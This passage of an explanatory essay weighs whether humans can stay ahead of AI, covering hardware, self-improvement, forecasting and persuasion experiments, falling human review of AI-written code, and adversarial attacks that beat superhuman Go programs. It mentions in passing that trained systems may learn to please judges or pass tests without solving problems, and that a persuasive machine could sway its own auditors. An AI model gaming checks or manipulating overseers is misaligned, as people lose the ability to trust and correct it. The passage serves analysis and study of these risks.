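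Chalmers thought a disaster was less likely to stop such machines than people's unwillingness to build them or active efforts to prevent them. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States wouldn't try it, since a foreign power might then build the machines first.

### Brains and computers as hardware

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 120 metres a second, and light travels more than two million times faster. At that speed, a nerve signal takes a little over a thousandth of a second to cross the 15 centimetres from the front of the brain to the back. Light covers about 375 kilometres in the same time, so the parts of a machine could be in different cities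 and still exchange signals as quickly as the front and back of a brain.

The brain also has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, and its owners can expand it by adding more processors.

The brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, so these figures don't show that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person. The brain also does a great deal with very little power. Nautilus' *Why is the human brain so efficient* compares the precision of computers and brains. A 32-bit number can represent more than four billion values, while a neuron's firing rate is precise to one part in 100 at best, because biological noise makes it vary by a few per cent. Yet a professional tennis player can follow a serve at 160 miles an hour, and the article concludes that the brain's calculations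 are "neither slow nor imprecise".

Nobody knows how much computation would be enough to match a brain. Open Philanthropy consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating it: modelling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from a part whose function computers can already imitate, working from the brain's energy use, and working from how much its parts communicate. None of these directly shows the minimum needed, since a program might solve the same problems with less computation than neurons use. The hardware figures are therefore better evidence that the brain isn't at a physical limit than of how fast a thinking machine would be.

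Copying is probably a bigger advantage than raw speed. Bostrom points out on Edge, a website of essays by scientists, that each copy of a machine can begin with all the knowledge its predecessors have accumulated. A person has to learn everything from birth. By one estimate, people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, talking or playing a game. At that rate, 20 years of waking life come to about half a gigabyte, which a computer can copy in seconds. The estimate may be too low, but only an enormous error would make human learning as fast as copying.

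### Speed, number and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three ways a machine could surpass people. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At 1,000 times human speed, it would get through a 40-year career's worth of thinking in about 15 days. The outside world would seem extremely slow to it, because a chemical reaction or a reply from a colleague would take as long as ever. Walsh objects that speed alone achieves little, since a dog whose brain ran faster would still think about squirrels. But the dog example only shows that speed can't make up for abilities a mind lacks, and a faster physicist would already have the ability to think about physics.

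A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, as the copies in Karnofsky's argument would. It does best on tasks that divide into independent parts. A thousand people can search a thousand square kilometres of forest much faster than one person can, but they can't understand a novel in a thousandth of the time by dividing up its pages, because the later pages depend on the earlier ones.

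Some of the reading group's members doubted that adding minds helps much with science. One had used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, but he hadn't put his data online, so his figures are only suggestive. He blamed the way science is organised, because nobody can read most of what other researchers publish. Another, who worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, thought that the easy discoveries had already been made. His first experiment had been simple, and each one after it was far more complicated. Copies of a machine that could share memories would lose less to poor communication, but they would face the same hard experiments.

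A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however many of them try and however long they take. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between people and other animals. A million chimpanzees given a million years wouldn't prove a theorem, because they lack some mental ability that proofs require. Most people imagine this kind of superiority when they hear "superintelligence", but it is the hardest kind to give evidence for, since people can't describe ideas they are unable to have.

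### Deutsch on universal explainers

David Deutsch denies that any mind could surpass people in quality, because he holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He set out his reasons in *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

A brain can run any program that a computer can, given enough speed and memory, and technology could in principle extend both. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some ideas may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, perhaps because understanding them requires hardware that human brains lack. Deutsch answers that any such hardware would be a kind of computer. If a woman were born without the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight, a device could give her that insight by working out which signals the missing part would have sent and sending them, so no concept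 would be permanently closed to her.

The LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* includes an objection from someone who says that in kindergarten he could have learned to carry out every basic step of any computation, but would have had no idea why he was doing it. A person can perform each step of an argument without understanding it. Deutsch could reply that the child lacked the right knowledge rather than the right kind of brain. He may be right, but an adult might have the same trouble with a proof whose central idea required thinking about 10,000 facts at once.

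Even if Deutsch is right, his view doesn't imply that people would stay ahead of machines. He expects an artificial general intelligence to have the same intellectual range as people, so speed and memory would decide who was ahead in practice. He himself mentions route-planning problems that no human could finish within the age of the universe. If two rival companies employ equally good engineers but one company's engineers think 1,000 times faster, the other company will gain little from being able to understand the winning design a century later.

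Deutsch answers that people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that anyone can expand the speed and memory of a human brain so easily. Even if someone did, it isn't clear that humans would keep their lead, since most of that person's thinking might happen in the added hardware. Chalmers counts brains with such implants as artificial in his argument.

### Chollet on surroundings and culture

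François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". In his view, people solve problems with language, books, tools and the help of others, so a better brain in the same surroundings wouldn't achieve much more.

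He gives two examples. A human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might never learn to control its eight arms, because it is born prepared for hands and a moving head. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, don't develop human intelligence and can't acquire language later.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the research institute MIRI, argues that the examples show less than Chollet thinks. Human children have always grown up among people, so evolution had no reason to build a brain that could develop without them. Yet the same brain works in surroundings that evolution never prepared it for, such as the Moon. People could probably also learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a control panel, as they learn to fly aircraft.

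A chimpanzee raised in a human home has much the same surroundings as the children there, but it doesn't learn to read or do algebra. So surroundings can't be the only bottleneck, though culture adds a great deal to a brain that can use it. In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Jebari and Lundborg distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Chollet is right that techne explains much of what people achieve now, but machines can have it too, since LLMs can run software and search libraries.

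Chollet's claim about the pace of improvement is stronger. In an earlier blog post, *The Singularity is not coming*, he argued that science advances at a steady rate even though the number of scientists and their resources grow exponentially. He concluded that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate unless it kept getting exponentially more computing power. In the *François Chollet* episode of the AI Podcast, he accepted that systems can improve themselves, but said that improving one part makes another the bottleneck.

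If half the time in a research project is spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, a machine that thought infinitely fast would only double the project's speed. To make the project ten times faster, the machine would have to eliminate 90 per cent of the total time, so it would also need quicker experiments or far fewer of them. In general, removing a fraction p of the time multiplies the speed by 1 ÷ (1 − p).

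Chollet's bottlenecks, such as the time experiments take, could prevent an intelligence explosion, but they give people no advantage over machines, because human scientists have to wait just as long. A machine that used the same results better would still outperform them, and the bottlenecks would only limit how quickly the gap widened.

### Models that outplay their teachers

Another argument for a ceiling is that an LLM learns to predict text that people wrote, so it seems the best it can do is write as well as they did. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* using chess, where it is easy to measure the skill of both the model and the players whose games it was trained on.

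Zhang and colleagues trained several small networks to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game. They took the games from Lichess, a free chess website whose records for the first ten months of 2023 contain about a billion games. One network was trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The researchers gave the networks no representation of the board and no rules. They then had each network play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength. A network lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

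The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. With a rating gap of about 500, the network trained on players up to 1000 would normally take more than 90 per cent of the points in a match against the best player it had learned from.

They did so only when Zhang and colleagues lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of moves is. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position, and 10 per cent choose each of six poor moves. At a temperature of 1, a network that has learned these proportions plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. Halving the temperature squares each proportion and rescales them to add up to one, which raises the best move's share to about 73 per cent. At a temperature near zero, the network almost always plays the best move.

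Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players. They all blunder sometimes, but in different ways, so the most popular move is often better than what any one of them would play. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting, a network that exactly copies how often the players choose each move can never do better than the best of them. In the experiment, most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions.

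The third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves and think this is why. A vote can't correct a mistake that most voters share. They warn against treating their result as evidence of superintelligence, since it shows a network removing errors rather than finding ideas that no human expert could have.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two ways in which an imitator can surpass its sources. The imitator can learn from each expert in their best field, so that one model knows more medicine than any lawyer and more law than any doctor. It can also combine what different experts know to answer questions none of them could answer alone. The paper leaves out a fourth possibility, which it calls skill discovery. Imitation may well have a ceiling there, but that ceiling would be above the level of any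 individual teacher.

### Practice without teachers

AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program that beat Lee Se-dol, learned without human games. It started with the rules of Go and random play. Before each move it looked ahead at possible continuations, which usually gave a better choice than its first guess. Its developers trained its neural network to make that better choice immediately and to predict who would win, then had it play again. As MIRI points out in its reply to Chollet, three days of this took it far beyond any human player, although people had been building up knowledge of the game for centuries.

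Yudkowsky adds that humanity must have taught itself in a similar way, since it had no other teacher. The comparison is loose, because Go has exact rules and a definite winner. A program can play millions of games and learn from every result, whereas people had to learn from real events such as harvests and wars.

Developers now use a related method to train LLMs on problems with answers that a program can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematical or programming problem, the program tests the results, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 500 independent attempts, and it can then learn from a solution that no person supplied. If it never succeeds, it has nothing to learn from, so developers have to provide problems ranging from easy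 to hard.

The method needs a reliable check. Computers can tell whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, but no program can determine whether a novel is good or a peace treaty will last. The treaty's outcome becomes clear only after decades, and nobody can try it 500 times. Developers can ask people to judge such work, or train another model to imitate their judgments. The system may then learn to please the judges, and it is hard to train it to recognize merits that they miss. Even a computer's check can fail if the system finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

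We should therefore expect machines to surpass people first at tasks whose results are easy to check, and this fits what some sceptics report. The neuroscientist Anil Seth says in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that AI systems are very good at coding and mathematical proofs but not at common-sense reasoning. The lack of a clear signal is a real obstacle for other tasks, but it doesn't limit machines to the human level, since people also had to learn diplomacy and business from slow and confusing results.

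### AI research done by AI

Walsh wrote in *2062* that nobody had built a self-improving machine. By 2026, machines were helping to build their successors. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in September that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure, so the figure depends partly on how well those models judge Claude.

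Claude leading a quarter of the work doesn't by itself make research much faster. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time and Claude's part took no time, the rest would take as long as before, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, machines would have to do half the work. The true effect could be larger if Claude also helped with the work people led, or smaller if people spent the time they saved checking Claude's work.

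Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, dismisses talk of a singularity as hype in the Live Science article, but he accepts that the point where AI systems improve mainly because AI writes and optimises their code is "certainly a thing slowly arriving". He compares this to using a tool to make a better tool, which people have done since they first worked flint, and which programmers have done for decades with software that translates and speeds up their code. Those earlier tools never chose what to work on next. If Claude's lead role includes such choices, the comparison is starting to fail, though a human supervisor can still overrule those choices.

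Some of the disagreement comes from using terms loosely. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all the work to machines doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon run out. Anthropic's figure is evidence of self-improvement in this broad sense, but not of Chalmers's third premise, which requires each generation to improve the next by as much as the previous one did.

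### How soon and how far

The case against a ceiling doesn't establish when machines will pass people. Chalmers allowed that human-level AI could take centuries and said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at more than half. A method can be extendible and still improve slowly if each step needs a new idea or a new power station. Someone who expects people to be ahead in 2100 could accept that there is no ceiling and disagree only about the pace.

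Machines also have limits. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, lists some confident predictions about machines that have since proved wrong, including one from 1997 about beating a top professional at Go. He thinks the only certain limits on every machine are that it can't break the laws of physics and can't compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't. For instance, a superintelligence couldn't send a message faster than light or write a program that solves the halting problem.

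These limits also apply to people, unless Penrose is right about the brain. They leave much room above the human level, because no law of physics requires a mind to fit inside a skull or to use signals that travel at only 120 metres a second.

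## The position that people with tools stay ahead

Even if minds far above the human level are possible, people might not fall behind them, because people can use powerful machines as tools. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor defend a version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it to electricity. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that he expects AI to transform cognitive work over decades rather than months or years. He and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but they reject the comparison between a machine and an unaided human brain.

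### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans became dominant through knowledge and tools rather than better brains, as the history of people and gorillas also suggests. They say that modern humans are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors who lived before technology. They conclude that the important quantity is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Because AI adds to people's power as earlier tools did, they see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

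Machines can use tools too, so this argument works only if people keep directing the machine's power, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is possible. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power with audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs, most of which engineers already use for other technology.

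People who hold this position admit that humans are slow, and that in chess a person paired with a program can hardly do better than accept the program's move. But they think few real tasks are like chess. Where a job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people run the rest. In many other areas, they believe, trained people already perform close to the best possible level, because the remaining errors come from chance.

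They name two such areas. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They add that a precise version of these predictions would have to specify how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as limited patience.

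This prediction would hold even if machines tied with people, so it doesn't say that people will stay ahead. The prediction is also limited in time, because Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's and say they don't know what will come after it. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. Anyone who defends a permanent human lead has to claim a good deal more than they do.

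### Forecasting

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the available information gives an event a probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and can expect a score of 0.21, where lower is better, while one who says 60 per cent can expect 0.22. Nobody can remove the 0.21 without better information. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of error irreducible, and think trained forecasters have removed most of the other error.

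In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI models, but projected that the models could pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth.

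The Cup only partly matches the prediction. Its questions covered more than geopolitics, including whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. It also ranked whoever entered, instead of matching machines against a selected team of trained forecasters. One win doesn't establish a meaningful lead when people took two of the next three places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, which builds these systems, calls such tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. But he also says top human forecasters already use AI in their research, so at least some of the people the machines beat probably had tools.

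Parity on ForecastBench is compatible with the prediction, since the machines had not pulled ahead. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, says that events have falsified the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. It is too strong to say that the forecasting prediction has already been falsified, though it may be soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor's fullest defence of the prediction, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, appeared in September 2025, a year before the Cup. They were answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued that there was no reason for evolution to have made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. They replied that they had always meant people with tools. Better polls and better training reduce forecasting error, and AI can supply some of both, so progress in AI also improves human forecasting.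 They added that forecasting needs only fairly simple computation, so a machine's speed gives it no decisive advantage.

The machines' main advantage, however, seems to be reading speed. The forecaster at Preseen says an LLM can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, his company's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. Reading more can reduce error that looked irreducible. Suppose a forecaster gives every event of some kind a 70 per cent chance, and 70 per cent of them happen. Further reading might show that half of these events have a 95 per cent chance and the other half 45 per cent. The best expected score would then fall from 0.21 to about 0.15.

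A person could have the machine do this reading and then make the forecast herself, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. But she stays ahead only if her forecast is better than the one the machine would have made from the same documents.

It is also unclear how far machines could surpass the best people. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on film takings, which might mean the models were already near the limit of possible accuracy. The post responds that leagues deliberately keep sport unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. It estimates about a 70 per cent chance that machines will far surpass top humans.

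People may stay ahead for longer on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, another post on the same blog, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters, but had not finished measuring the gap. Conditional questions matter most to anyone choosing between policies, so a human lead on them is more useful than a lead on ordinary questions would be.

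### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI persuader for a median of about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

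The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, could spend paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
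| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. In a like-for-like analysis, the gap between them and the AI shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

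The AI did no better than the coached debaters once the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length. It normally answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect very well, whether or not the claims were true.

This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who chose persuasion as an area where human slowness wouldn't matter. They could answer that the machine showed no greater skill at equal speed, but people who use a machine to persuade others have no reason to slow it down.

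In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

None of this directly tests the prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interest. Changing one's mind about a policy doesn't require giving anything up, and Narayanan and Kapoor had objected in advance to tests like the one with Save the Children. When an earlier study measured whether an AI could persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, they pointed out that people often give to charity of their own accord. A proper test would measure whether an AI is better than skilled swindlers at getting people to do something they would regret,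 but few ethics committees would approve it.

The human persuaders also had no AI help during the conversations and couldn't paste in prepared text. A canvasser allowed to send the AI's messages as her own would probably have done about as well as the AI. The claim that people with tools keep up would then hold, but this wouldn't show that the canvasser contributed anything.

The results do weaken the reason behind the prediction. If the debaters had been close to the limit of what persuasion can do, the AI couldn't have moved opinions about one and a half times as far as they did. But the effects were mostly short-lived. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared for both.

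Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, *At a glance*, runs to August 2026. The persuasion study first appeared in June, and no essay listed after that has a title about persuasion or forecasting. Their published replies therefore address the earlier evidence rather than these results.

### Whether a human partner improves on the machine

A person with a machine never has to do worse than the machine alone, because she can always accept its answer. But if she always accepts it, she adds nothing. To do better than the machine alone, people have to overrule it sometimes and be right when they do.

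Chess players with computers once stayed ahead of computers playing alone. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed players any help they liked. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. They ran several chess programs on three ordinary computers and were good at deciding which program to trust in each position. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, wrote in 2010 that a weak player with a machine and a better way of working had proved superior to a strong computer alone.

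The advantage disappeared as chess programs improved, until not even a grandmaster could spot their mistakes. Correspondence players may still consult programs for days over a single move, but nearly all top-level games now end in draws. People who use the programs still keep up with them but add almost nothing to their play.

Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so a human partner might be more useful in other tasks. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI.

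The results differed depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination beat them both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Combinations did better at creating things than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results concerned creation. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and many were much simpler than today's LLMs.

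A little algebra explains why a good machine is hard to help. Suppose that it gives the right answer in a share m of cases. Its partner overrules a share a of its right answers and a share c of its wrong ones, and always finds the right answer when she overrules a wrong one. Together they are right in this share of cases:

m(1 − a) + (1 − m)c

This is more than m only if c ÷ a is greater than m ÷ (1 − m). With a machine that is right 70 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 2.3 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 90 per cent she has to be more than nine times as likely, and at 99 per cent more than 99 times. If she overrules one right answer in 20, she has to catch more than 45 per cent of the 90 per cent machine's mistakes to improve on it, and she can't improve on the 99 per cent machine even if she catches every mistake.

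So as the machine improves, a human partner whose judgment stays the same goes from improving the results to worsening them. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. A hospital might reasonably accept a few more minor errors if its doctors catch the fatal ones. People can also focus on the cases that the machine flags as uncertain, if those flags are reliable.

### More code than people can review

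Software companies now have years of records on what happens when machines produce more work than people can check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting.

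The company roughly reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by then AI had written about 90 per cent of them. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI use, but warn that developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use it. The company gave its staff unlimited access to commercial AI tools, so most firms should probably expect a smaller rise.

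Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the total had also grown, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. Human reviewers commented on 39 per cent of pull requests before the change and only 21 per cent afterwards. In both periods, they approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

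The code didn't obviously get worse. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Either the code had no such problems and much of the human review had been adding little, or it did and people had begun to lose track of what the machines were doing. Both possibilities are a problem for the view that human checks keep people ahead.

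Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI without an explicit review, and that contributors with little responsibility for the code got theirs through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations and found that human review was rarest for the contributors it classes as "fleet operators", whose rate fell below 30 per cent. That rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the study could detect any use of AI, so automation may explain part of the shortfall but not all.

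Narayanan and Kapoor expected something like this. They wrote in 2025 that a human who has to approve every decision either ends up approving them without really checking or loses out to a competitor with fewer checks. They favour less constant control, including the use of simpler, more reliable AI systems to watch over more capable ones. The automated reviewers at He's company might count as an example. They also predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what machines should do and overseeing them. In a May 2026 newsletter post, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and three colleagues accept that evidence is mounting of AI agents working on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

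### Judging and directing the machine

The position therefore depends on people still being able to judge what a machine does and direct it towards what they want. They don't have to be able to do the work themselves. A patient can tell whether a treatment has stopped the pain without knowing any chemistry, and a mathematician can use Lean to check a proof she couldn't have found. Supervising machines, like training them, is easiest where the results are quick to check, and much harder where a mistake stays hidden for years or only another machine can detect it.

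Persuasion makes judging even harder. Participants in Hackenburg's experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up. A machine could use the same persuasive ability on its auditors. Narayanan and Kapoor say control will be much easier if worries about superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded, so these results matter to their wider argument even though they don't test the exact prediction.

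Directing a machine is also different from being more capable than it. The owner of a football club decides whom to hire and what to pay, but couldn't take a player's place on the pitch. People might likewise direct machines for a long time after the machines had surpassed them at every task of the kind listed in the argument about danger. They would be in charge but no longer ahead, and would stay in charge only as long as the machines and rival humans didn't override their decisions.

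Narayanan and Kapoor think markets and regulators will keep people in charge, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. As evidence, they cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which they describe as cautious, became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But a car crash is public, and investigators can usually work out which company's car was involved. When a company stops reading the code its machines write, nothing visible happens until the code fails, and in the meantime its output figures look better than those of a competitor that still reads everything.

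## Where human leads have ended and where they remain

People and machines are easiest to compare on single tasks that both have attempted. Games provide the longest records of such comparisons.

### Chess and Go

In February 1996 Deep Blue became the first program to win a game against a reigning world chess champion under tournament conditions, but Garry Kasparov still won the match 4–2. He lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½. That didn't quite end the human lead, because three matches between top players and programs in 2002 and 2003 ended in ties. The lead was gone by 2006, when a program running on an ordinary desktop computer beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik, and nobody has staged a major match since.

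The gap today is enormous. Magnus Carlsen leads the world rankings for December 2026 with a rating of 2804, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026), and is the only player above 2800. The program Stockfish 18 has a rating of 3829 on one of the lists in Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. If d is the difference between two ratings, the weaker player's expected score per game is:

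1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. With a rating difference of 1,025, Carlsen could expect about 2.7 points from 1,000 games, which is five or six draws and no wins. This estimate is rough because programs earn these ratings by playing one another, in this case from shuffled starting positions, and no games connect their scale to the human one. The true gap could be much smaller or larger, but the programs are clearly ahead.

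AlphaGo's victory over Lee Se-dol in 2016 also seemed to settle the matter in Go. Then Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could give KataGo's neural network any position and see its output, but it couldn't inspect the network's internal workings. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

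The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo barely looked ahead, and a simple rule about when to pass prevented it. Wang and colleagues added that rule and trained a new adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo didn't detect the threat until it was too late. The new adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

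Yet the adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned the ring strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the same attack works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three ways to repair the weakness:

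- **Practice on known traps.** KataGo's developers had started a small share of its practice games from positions with dangerous rings. The improved program never lost to the original adversary. After more training, which took 8 per cent of the computing power spent on the defence, the adversary won 92 per cent of games again.
- **An arms race.** Over nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then looked for a new weakness. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the final defender's computing power, still won 81 per cent of games when the defender used a moderate amount of search.
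- **A different kind of network.** Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that handles the board differently from KataGo's. The ring attack beat that too.

The variants of the attack look similar to people, who find them about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

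KataGo plays far better than people in ordinary games and worse than an amateur in a few strange ones. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears a conflict with a more capable machine, since that machine might have similar weaknesses. But the attackers found KataGo's weakness by repeatedly playing a program against an unchanging copy of it. People would find it much harder to discover a weakness in a machine that kept learning, or one they had no copy of.

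### Tests built to be hard for machines

Researchers have also written tests to find what machines can't do. ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with the unfamiliar games described earlier. Humanity's Last Exam contains about 2,500 difficult academic questions written by specialists in many fields.

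| Test | Best score at launch | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5% (March 2025) | 84.6%, Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | 11 months |
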